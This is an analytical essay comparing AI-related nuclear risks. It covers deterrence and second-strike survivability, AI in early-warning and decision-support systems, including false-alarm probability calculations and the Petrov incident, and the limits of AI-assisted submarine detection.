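# Which AI-related nuclear risk matters most: deterrence, verification and governance compared

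## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and ways to rank risks

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and the officers responsible for those weapons have begun to plan for artificial intelligence (AI). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, telling the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. The commander also promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a human must authorise any use of nuclear weapons. AI could also affect nuclear risk from outside the command system, for instance by helping one state find another's submarines. Specialists disagree about which of these dangers deserves attention first, partly because they interpret the facts differently and partly because they use different criteria to set priorities.

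### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the act look too harmful to itself or too unlikely to succeed. With nuclear weapons, the harm is retaliation, and the strength of that threat depends on the weapons that would survive to carry it out. This makes second-strike capability important, meaning a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A disarming first strike, by contrast, is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used.

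If one state could destroy all of a rival's weapons in a single strike, it might be tempted to try in a bad enough crisis. The rival, knowing this, would have a reason to fire early rather than lose its forces. Both temptations weaken if a good part of the rival's force would survive, because the attacker would gain nothing and the defender could wait. Strategists define strategic stability as a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a first strike against a state with a secure second strike would be "suicidal".

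States secure that ability in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that move around. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, the probability that a weapon arrives at its target is the product of three numbers: its reliability, the chance that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and the chance that it gets through enemy defences. A hypothetical force might have 300 warheads that are 90 per cent reliable and face defences that stop one in ten. If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, the expected number that still arrive is 300 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 24. Few leaders would consider losing two dozen cities a victory, so a disarming strike has to be nearly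 perfect.

Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a second strike, two of which correspond to terms in that product. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch (strategists call complete success a "splendid first strike") or build missile defences good enough to stop any that survive. It can also disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, so the weapons survive but their crews never receive the order.

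None of this ends conflict. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in the same 80,000 Hours interview that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the issue and which will run the higher risk of escalation. A weaker state can hold off a stronger one by threatening steps that might get out of control. So the peace that deterrence is supposed to keep depends partly on a real danger of war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with the theory, but could also be due to luck.

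### The command system

Nuclear retaliation depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Most of the public detail concerns the American system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems within it, on the ground, in the air and in space.

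*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources. Planning means writing and revising the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction means carrying out the decision by transmitting orders to launch, to stop or to disable weapons, and by blocking unauthorised orders. Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces day to day. Cortino and Murphy warn that these functions would be hard to separate in a crisis.

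The whole system has to meet what American officials call the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. These goals conflict. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can let subordinates launch without them. This makes retaliation more certain, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that it also makes an unauthorised war more likely.

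### How long a leader has

Writers on nuclear risk often say that leaders would have 15 to 30 minutes to make a decision under missile attack. That is roughly the warning time for an intercontinental strike, and most of it is spent on things other than deciding. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the American sequence. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the warning centre in Colorado, to Strategic Command and to the Pentagon's command centre, where officers make a first judgement of its reliability. Radars, which use a different physical principle, can confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Meanwhile, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and eventually the president, who has a book of prepared strike options. After choosing one, the president proves his identity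 with a code card, and the command centre can send out the order within a minute.

Estimates of the part left for thought vary a good deal:

- The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* subtracts launch procedures (two minutes for land-based missiles, twelve for submarines) from a flight of under thirty minutes. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for the warning crews, the commanders and the president together.
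- Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.
- Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, puts the time to weigh alternatives at two or three minutes at best.

For missiles fired from nearby submarines, or between neighbours, Hays gives a total warning of only minutes.

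These deadlines apply in particular to launch on warning, the policy or option of launching nuclear weapons once a state detects an incoming attack, before it lands. Its appeal is that a state can launch missiles from fixed silos before the enemy destroys them. A leader can instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Lewis and Hays define "launch under attack" differently. Lewis uses it for firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, whereas Hays uses it for waiting until the first detonations. Hays adds that the United States deliberately leaves unclear which course it would take.

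A president may therefore wait before responding, since Congressional Research Service analysts point out that bombers already in the air and missiles on submarines could survive an attack and allow a later response. Waiting gives advisers time to understand what has happened and lowers the danger of retaliating against a false alarm, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* objects that any detonation on American soil would itself be a catastrophe. The few minutes allowed for a decision are thus partly a result of policy, and other states may be adopting a similar policy. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports a Pentagon claim from December 2025 that China was making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike".

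### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

A measure that stops a planned attack may do nothing to stop a mistake, so it helps to separate the ways nuclear use could happen.

Nuclear use is deliberate when a leader with a roughly correct view of the situation orders a strike to retaliate, to avoid losing a conventional war, or to destroy a rival's forces. It is inadvertent when a state uses nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack, or because of steps nobody meant as nuclear threats. For example, country A might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, and country B might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and fire its own nuclear weapons. Accidental use results from malfunction, human error or incomplete control over military forces, the causes that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) names in its definition of accidental escalation. It includes cases where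 an officer fires without orders.

False alarms are hard to classify under any such scheme. In 1979 a training tape at the North American warning centre produced a false warning, and officers held a threat assessment conference but did not escalate it to a missile attack conference. If a president had launched that day, the order would have been deliberate but caused by an error, which the definitions above class as inadvertent use. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, lists false alarms under accidental use, and rejects a simple split between intentional and inadvertent use because of cases like this. Wan's other three pathways are doctrinal use (as declared policy foresees), escalatory use (out of a crisis or conflict) and unauthorised use. The National Academies have a separate class, "misinformed nuclear war". The same event can therefore count as an accident in one study but not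 in another, so anyone comparing estimates of "accidental war" has to check what each one includes.

### Six candidates for first place

Six problems compete for priority in the debate over AI and nuclear weapons:

- AI in warning systems or in decision-support systems (software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options for a human who decides) could persuade leaders that an attack is under way when it is not.
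- AI could help a state locate submarines and mobile launchers well enough for a disarming first strike to look possible.
- AI could speed up conventional war, fabricate evidence of hostile acts or help further states to acquire nuclear weapons, and so produce crises that end in nuclear use.
- A state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from advanced AI might risk war to stop it.
- Governments lack agreed rules on what AI may do in and around nuclear forces.
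- Governments lack the means to check whether others keep such rules, at a time when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, has expired, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records.

Governance and verification gaps differ from the other risks because they matter only through the wars that better rules or checks might have prevented. Adding all six risks together therefore counts some of the same risk twice. Governance and verification are also closely linked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* presented four hypothetical futures for a 2025 workshop, based on two uncertainties, how far states put AI into their command systems and what norms they agree on. Even in the future where states hold AI back, enforcement remains difficult because each government defines a "critical function"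 in its own way.

### What "most important" could mean

There are at least five yardsticks, and a problem can come top on one and near the bottom on another.

Probability is the chance that a given danger leads to nuclear use within some period. The period has to be stated, since a danger that depends on future AI may be negligible over two years and serious over twenty. Severity is the harm that nuclear use would cause, which depends on whether it involves a single weapon used at sea or an exchange that destroys many cities. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm.

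AI's share of the risk is the part that would not exist without AI. Commanders received false warnings long before anyone proposed using machine learning in warning systems, so AI adds only part of the danger of false warning. A ban on AI in these systems can remove at most that part, while a policy that gives leaders more time to decide also reduces the older risk.

Reducibility is how much of the danger a feasible measure would remove. Ranking risks this way can reverse their order by severity. Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks of AI in nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, but considers it relatively easy to prohibit. Shanahan gives more attention to AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional systems, where it could influence a leader's judgement without anyone noticing.

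Neglect, finally, is how little people are already doing about a risk. Early work on a neglected risk usually achieves more than the same work on one that many people already study. But few people may be working on a risk because the governments concerned refuse to act, in which case an extra analyst changes nothing.

For someone deciding where to put money or effort, a simple formula ties these together:

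value of an effort = risk removed if states adopt a measure × increase in the chance that they adopt it

Probability, severity and reducibility go into the first factor. Neglect goes into the second, along with political resistance. Here is a made-up pair of problems, with the severity of the resulting war assumed equal:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing nuclear war in ten years | 2% | 0.5% |
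| Part of that risk the measure would remove | one tenth | three fifths |
| Risk removed if states adopt it | 0.2 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| Increase in the chance of adoption from a year's work | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Value of the year's work (reduction in the chance of war) | 2 in 100,000 | 15 in 100,000 |

Problem A is four times as likely to cause a war, but a year spent on B does seven and a half times as much good. This result is easy to overturn. If A's war would kill ten times as many people, A's value rises to the equivalent of 20 in 100,000 and A becomes the better choice. A is also the better choice if the year's work on B raises the chance of adoption by only half a percentage point, because B's value then falls to 1.5 in 100,000. The effect of such work on what governments do is probably the hardest number to estimate.

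The first factor can even be negative. Wan gives the example of taking nuclear weapons off high readiness, which some governments think protects against a mistaken launch and others think invites a first strike. Two analysts could agree on the probability of each kind of war and still disagree about whether that measure has any value.

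## Warning and launch decisions as the first priority

Almost every route to nuclear war depends on a leader's judgement of what is happening and how to respond. A false missile track, a naval battle that goes badly and a fear of losing the AI race would all reach a president as reports, assessments and proposed options. This is the main reason to treat the use of AI in warning and decision systems as the first priority. An error in these systems can start a war when there is no crisis, and it can also turn an existing crisis nuclear.

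Scale and tractability also support putting warning and launch decisions first. A war that began with launch on warning would probably be large, since a state would fire its silo-based missiles rather than lose them. A state can also reduce this danger alone. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that nobody could verify limits on a rival's military AI, whereas a government can restrain its own use without anyone else's agreement.

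The worry concerns the human who decides whether to launch, and the information that person has. It does not assume that a machine holds launch authority. Lin knows of no serious proposal for that, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) mentions analysts who would delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems.

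### What AI does in nuclear command today

The Federation's report summarises an unclassified workshop in February 2025, where 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks discussed AI in NC3. They agreed that AI was already part of these systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The United States uses "classic AI", programs that follow rules written by people, to combine data from several command centres and warn of an attack. The participants thought it was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

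Whether AI is already used in nuclear command depends on the definition. If rule-based programs count, it has been there for years, and the workshop considered that use low in risk. There is little public evidence about anything newer. Lin writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The workshop also heard that much of the American system is still too old to run modern AI, which gives planners some time to decide where it belongs.

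Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts a 2024 speech in which General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the nuclear forces need AI. The Federation notes his interest in using it for secure communications. Other projects apply AI directly to warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

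These projects do not yet amount to a rush. In a 2024 article, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. Revisiting that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judge that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp consider a modest advance of the kind they had called for, with much left to do.

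Their update places the most immediate danger outside the warning computers. If AI is spreading faster in ordinary intelligence work than in nuclear command, an AI error is more likely to reach a president through a briefing than through a missile alarm.

### From a wrong output to a launch order

The simplest failure is a false alarm, in which software classifies something harmless as an attack. Machine learning is prone to error when real conditions differ from its training data. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that because nuclear crises are rare, developers would have to train a warning system largely on data from other situations, which makes it more likely to misread a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, or craft inputs that look normal to people but fool the software.

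An officer then has a few minutes to judge the output. An engineer can in principle trace how a conventional program got from input to result. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and Lin argues that people generally cannot derive understandable rules by examining them. The officer can check whether the radar is working but may be unable to find out why the software produced its result.

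Lin describes an extreme case in which an automated chain turns raw satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, which satisfies a promise to keep a human in the loop, but knows only what the system has supplied. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, would make this worse. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were supervising it.

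A president then chooses a response from prepared options, so whoever or whatever prepares them has a good deal of influence over the decision. Software that ranks strike plans by expected damage to the enemy might put "wait for confirmation" last, or omit it because it is not a strike plan. Few leaders with two or three minutes to think would ask what was missing. The Federation's workshop placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI for nuclear forces, and its participants wanted more psychological research on how people react to how options are framed.

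AI can also produce reports faster than anyone can check them, and a reported incident from spring 2026 suggests the possible consequences. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials found the error only moments before the operation, according to a Guardian article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

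Gebru and Bender add that no other major outlet had verified CNN's account when they wrote. Even if every detail is right, a boarding would have had to lead to a fight, and the fight to a much larger war, before nuclear weapons were involved. Biddle's headline goes further than that. The incident is still useful evidence because it involved no nuclear system and no malfunction in the usual sense. A false statement in a document passed through a large organisation, and people started to act on it before anyone checked its source.

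The last step is the loss of time. Participants at the Federation's workshop saw that AI in NC3 might leave leaders less time to decide, although its supporters often promise more because software can sort data faster than officers can. Quick analysis encourages quick decisions, and if both sides speed up, the conflict moves faster and the time saved is lost. Staff may also lose the skill to do the work themselves, and a software failure in a crisis would then leave them worse off than before AI was introduced.

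### How much an alarm should count

How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on something that people easily overlook, which is how rare real attacks are. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let p be the chance of a real attack before the alarm sounds, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

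In an invented example, p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. Ten million occasions would include 100 real attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though it looks very accurate.

An "occasion" here has to mean an event that officers assess rather than a single satellite image. The American infrared satellites image the whole earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per image would mean eight or nine false alarms a day.

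If better software cut false alarms by 90 per cent, there would be about 1,000 of them against the same 99 real detections. That would be a big improvement, but still only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

A second sensor helps far more, provided that it fails for different reasons. If it has the same error rates and a warning counts only when both sensors raise the alarm, about 98 of the 100 real attacks still trigger a warning. False alarms fall to 10, because the second sensor repeats only one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. A double alarm is then real about 91 per cent of the time. The system misses two attacks in a hundred instead of one, which a state with submarines at sea can probably tolerate.

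American practice already follows this logic. According to a Nautilus Institute essay, US Strategic Command uses "dual phenomenology" to set the threat level of a possible missile event that satellites have detected. This means using two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. An odd reflection of sunlight can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it should not affect a radar.

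The starting probability, p, matters just as much. In a severe crisis, a leader might reasonably put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm from the original sensor would then be real about half the time. AI can therefore also do harm through a false intelligence report that makes war look imminent, because the report raises p and makes an alarm from the same sensors more convincing.

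### When one model reads both sensors

The jump from 1 per cent to 91 per cent came from multiplying two false alarm rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. A single AI model that combines both data streams into one assessment can make the errors dependent in several ways.

Developers will probably train a model that combines heat and radar signals on simulated attacks in which both appear together. The model may then learn to classify faint radar echoes as missiles when the heat signal is strong. If the heat signal is false, the radar "confirmation" would partly repeat the same error. A software fault, a corrupted input or a cyberattack can also affect the reading of both streams at once. And if officers receive one combined score, they may never learn that the radar alone showed nothing, even though disagreement between sensors is among the best signs of a false alarm.

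Even if only a small share of false alarms have a common cause, the second sensor becomes a much weaker check on the first. The table continues the invented example. Its last two rows assume that some of the first sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the second.

| Warning arrangement, over ten million occasions | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
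|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both raising the alarm | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 98 | about 1,010 | 9% |

If a tenth of the errors are shared, two sensors are no better than one improved sensor. The officers using them might still believe they had the 91 per cent version.

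In Lin's account of the 1979 false alarm, all the sensor data came from a training tape. A realistic exercise tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI assigned to combine early-warning data and decide whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have concluded that it was. Someone had to look outside the data to discover the mistake. More sensors would not have helped if the tape had supplied their readings too.

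Engineers can avoid much of this by building separate models for separate sensors, showing officers each result before any combined one, and keeping a route to the raw data that bypasses the AI. This fits one of Lin's tests for a safer application, that people can separate the AI from the rest of the system and carry on competently without it. The Pentagon has not made public the design choices that determine whether the Defense Innovation Unit's project would meet that test.

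### Petrov's reasons

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. Messmer writes that the false alarm came from unusual sunlight through clouds, and that Petrov later received a reprimand for not following protocol.

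He had two reasons for doubt, and both fit the calculation above. He thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, because a disarming strike would need to destroy nearly everything. He also knew that the system was new and had been tested little, so its false alarm rate might be high. The first reason alone could reduce the chance that an alarm was real from 1 per cent to one or two in ten thousand, if only one real attack in a hundred would look like this but a large share of false alarms would.

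Neither reason was in the sensor data, so people who want humans to keep this job often cite the episode. Soviet doctrine held that an incoming attack probably called for immediate retaliation, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* concludes that it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI in Petrov's position would have been as prudent. A narrow classifier would have had no information about American strategy. A current general-purpose model with access to intelligence reports might well identify five missiles as an implausible first strike, but it is uncertain whether it would do so reliably if its designers had built in a doctrine of immediate retaliation.

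The case is not strong evidence for trusting human judgement either. One officer made the right decision by departing from the rules, but we can infer little from that about how often other officers would have done the same.

Petrov's place in the chain of command may be the more useful lesson. His job was to decide whether to report an alarm to his superiors, not whether to launch. That task is part of early warning, where AI is already used to some extent. Lin notes that official promises to keep humans in the loop clearly cover the launch decision but may not cover the assessment of warning data. A state could therefore automate Petrov's job without breaking such a promise.

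### Bad decisions on good information

All of the failures so far involve some error in what a leader is told. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that accurate information can also lead to disaster. Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on risk perception, and they start from two weaknesses in human judgement. One is "psychic numbing", in which feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths can register as a statistic. The other is narrow attention. A leader focused on saving troops or stopping an attack can overlook slower, vaguer harms such as famine and a changed climate.

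Their evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end it sooner with no more American troops killed. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another read that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in the first group and 27.6 per cent in the second, although the death toll was twenty times higher.

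The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side and asked them to reconsider. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, which had become more attractive because it looked moderate by comparison. Slovic and Lin connect this effect to a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

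The experiment involved no AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than a president with advisers. It does suggest that accurate information has limited benefits, because every participant had correct casualty figures and many still chose the strike. Applying this to AI requires the inference that software producing more warnings, images and interpretations than people can absorb will worsen existing human weaknesses. In one of Slovic and Lin's hypothetical cases, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

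Slovic and Lin therefore want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. But McDermott (2026) observes that many leaders of new or aspiring nuclear powers run personalised regimes, where neither institutions nor public opinion restrain them much. Leaving the launch decision to a human is less reassuring in those regimes than in a system where several people can object.

### Could AI make warning safer?

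There is a serious argument that AI could make missile warning more reliable, and that keeping it out would therefore increase expected deaths. Agahi describes several ways software could improve on older systems. It can judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, and compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known ones. It can also look for signs of faulty equipment in sensor readings, since such faults caused several past false alarms. Messmer adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think and de-escalate.

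In the earlier example, an AI check that worked independently of the existing sensors and wrongly confirmed only one in ten of their false alarms would remove the other nine. Some participants at the Federation's workshop also thought AI might offset human biases by presenting a more balanced analysis. Lin, though not enthusiastic about AI, sees a use for it in vetting the people who handle nuclear weapons and controlling physical access to the weapons.

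The reply is that AI may improve accuracy without reducing risk. The risk depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on each one. If there were 10,000 false alarms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch, the result would be one mistaken war on average. If AI cut the alarms to 1,000 but its good reputation raised the chance of a launch to 1 in 500, the average would be two. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would find it harder to doubt. Nobody knows whether trust would grow faster than accuracy, and experiments on how people use AI advice can resolve only part of that question.

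These systems are also hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm, and the trials would have to resemble a real crisis. Engineers can simulate missile launches, but they know much less about how to simulate a nuclear confrontation with a frightened opponent who may be jamming the sensors. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on politics and military context. The Northrop software is for detection.

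On balance, the counterargument is strong for narrow tools that check sensors or filter out objects that are obviously not missiles, if officers can still see each source of evidence separately. It is much weaker for systems that estimate an enemy's intentions or recommend a response, because there is little verified data to test them against and no time to review their output.

A deeper objection to ranking this danger first is that much of it comes from launch on warning rather than from AI. Lin points out that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so mistaken signals would matter less whatever software produced them. The Federation likewise recommends comparing any AI system with changes in doctrine or organisation that might provide the same decision time at lower risk, and reports that the United States had no agreed method for this comparison. Angry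 Planet describes a 2025 meeting of Nobel laureates, who asked nuclear-armed states for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

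## The survival of retaliatory forces as the first priority

A leader can risk waiting out an alarm only if the country's weapons would survive an attack in the meantime. This is why many strategists make the survival of retaliatory forces their first priority. If AI revealed where a state's submarines were, its leaders might feel they had to act on alarms within minutes, and every flaw in its warning software would matter more.

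Gottemoeller (2021), formerly the chief American negotiator of New START, argues that near-ubiquitous sensors and large-scale data analysis are making it possible to find mobile missiles and submarines reliably. Her title, *The Standstill Conundrum*, refers to a world in which states can no longer be sure of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Britain and France would have particular reason to worry, since both have kept their arsenals small on the assumption that enough weapons would survive an attack.

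The threat to retaliatory forces ranks high on severity because a disarming strike on Russia or China would take hundreds or even thousands of warheads. AI's contribution to the threat also looks large, since the fear is that new ways of processing data will expose forces that older methods could not find. The probability of this happening is much harder to establish, and depends mostly on physics, geography and cost.

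In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. They thought AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, partly by helping states track retaliatory forces, and that rivals' beliefs about AI might matter as much as its real abilities. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it came before current AI systems and more recent engineering work on detection. Geist has since argued, as Lalwani noted on 80,000 Hours, that AI could also improve military deception, which helps the side that is hiding its forces.

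In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) examined the three ways to undermine a second strike: destroying the arsenal, cutting off the order to retaliate and stopping the surviving missiles. They concluded that AI could help with each but would probably not make any of them reliable. Destroying the arsenal has attracted the most technical work, and it begins with finding mobile weapons.

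### Finding a submarine

Sea water is almost opaque to radar, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from machinery and propellers. It gives the direction of a noise but not a reliable distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to locate the target. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. This works even against a very quiet submarine, but the submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, and can move off.

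Submarines also distort the earth's magnetic field, create faint electric fields and leave wakes that can reach the surface. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assesses each of these signals as a way to find a missile submarine that patrols slowly and at depth:

| Signal and sensor | Reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery and propeller noise (passive sonar) | 10 km in Stefanick's worked example | Quieter submarines, noisier seas |
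| Echo of a sound pulse (active sonar) | Varies with the sea and the equipment | Gives away the hunter |
| Magnetic distortion | About 1 km | Weakens with the cube of distance; decoys |
| Electric field | Tens of metres | Natural background noise |
| Surface wake (satellite radar) | Wide areas from orbit | Fades if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind strong; jamming |
| Reflected laser light (lidar) | Upper layers of the sea | Cloud, decoys |

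Better sensors help less than one might expect. Some developers claim that quantum magnetometers could detect a submarine at 6 km. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so at 6 km it would be 216 times (6³) fainter than at 1 km. Stefanick also thinks decoys would fool a sensor that sensitive very easily. Sensors with a 1 km range would each cover about 3 square kilometres, so covering the 3 million square kilometres that Stefanick assumes for Russian patrols would take close to a million of them.

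Power and weather limit the use of lidar from space to find submarines. A satellite moves at about 7 km a second, so it would need roughly 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit a submarine ten metres wide three times as it passed. At one joule per pulse, that requires a 2-kilowatt laser, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. The laser would also scan only a narrow strip of sea. Lidar does not work through cloud, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait varies between 50 and nearly 80 per cent.

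Without a reliable view from above, a navy has to search. If the submarine moves at random and the hunter has no idea where it is, then

chance of having found it = 1 − e^(−area swept ÷ area of the region)

The chance of finding a given submarine never quite reaches 1, because it can move into water that has already been searched. In Stefanick's example, five missile submarines patrol separate regions of 600,000 square kilometres. Two American attack submarines search each region at 10 km an hour and detect anything within 10 km on either side, so together they sweep an area equal to the region's in about 63 days. After 180 days, they have about a 95 per cent chance of having found any given submarine and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five (0.95⁵). After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

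Those assumptions favour the hunters, who know the boundaries of each region, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. If AI doubled their detection range, the chance of finding all five in 60 days would rise from about 10 to about 45 per cent. That would be a major technical advance, but still a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. American submarines patrol areas roughly ten times larger, so searching them would take about ten times as long.

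A navy can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from port. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines in the Cold War, and a former commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that it could "know exactly where they were". American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones then, an advantage Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain. Following five Russian and five Chinese submarines on the scale of the example would also take 20 of the 50 attack submarines the United States had in 2022, in a crisis when the navy would want them for other tasks.

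### What machine learning adds

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described a plausible version of the AI threat. Thousands of sensors would gather sonar, magnetic and satellite radar data, while underwater drones patrolled the gaps. Machine-learning models would combine this with intercepted signals and human intelligence, filter out the noise and find patterns too faint for analysts to notice.

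Engineers can combine the data in two ways. Each sensor can process its own data and send a short report when it detects something, and a central program then combines these reports into tracks. This needs little communication but discards weak signals. Alternatively, every sensor can send its raw data, and the program looks for movement typical of a submarine before reporting a detection. Stefanick expects pooled raw data to reveal fainter targets and produce fewer false tracks. But this method requires sending large amounts of data out of hostile waters during a war, over links that the other side can jam or cut.

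False alarms are a harder problem. A search of a large area involves thousands or millions of yes-or-no decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty water. If software made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000, it would generate 240 false contacts a day. Some would line up by chance into a convincing track of a nonexistent submarine. According to Stefanick, once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking program can lose its real targets even with unlimited computing power. A better classifier reduces the number of false alarms, but it cannot recover a signal that is too faint to distinguish from noise, and the defender can add noise by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

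Stefanick reports that neural networks improve sonar, especially when combined with models of ocean physics, but that their performance still drops when the signal is weak. The Pentagon cleared the text for release in February 2024, so its account of AI is old, but Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, which included quantum sensors and satellites, only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and the improvement was incremental. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most areas, so the sea may also be getting harder to search.

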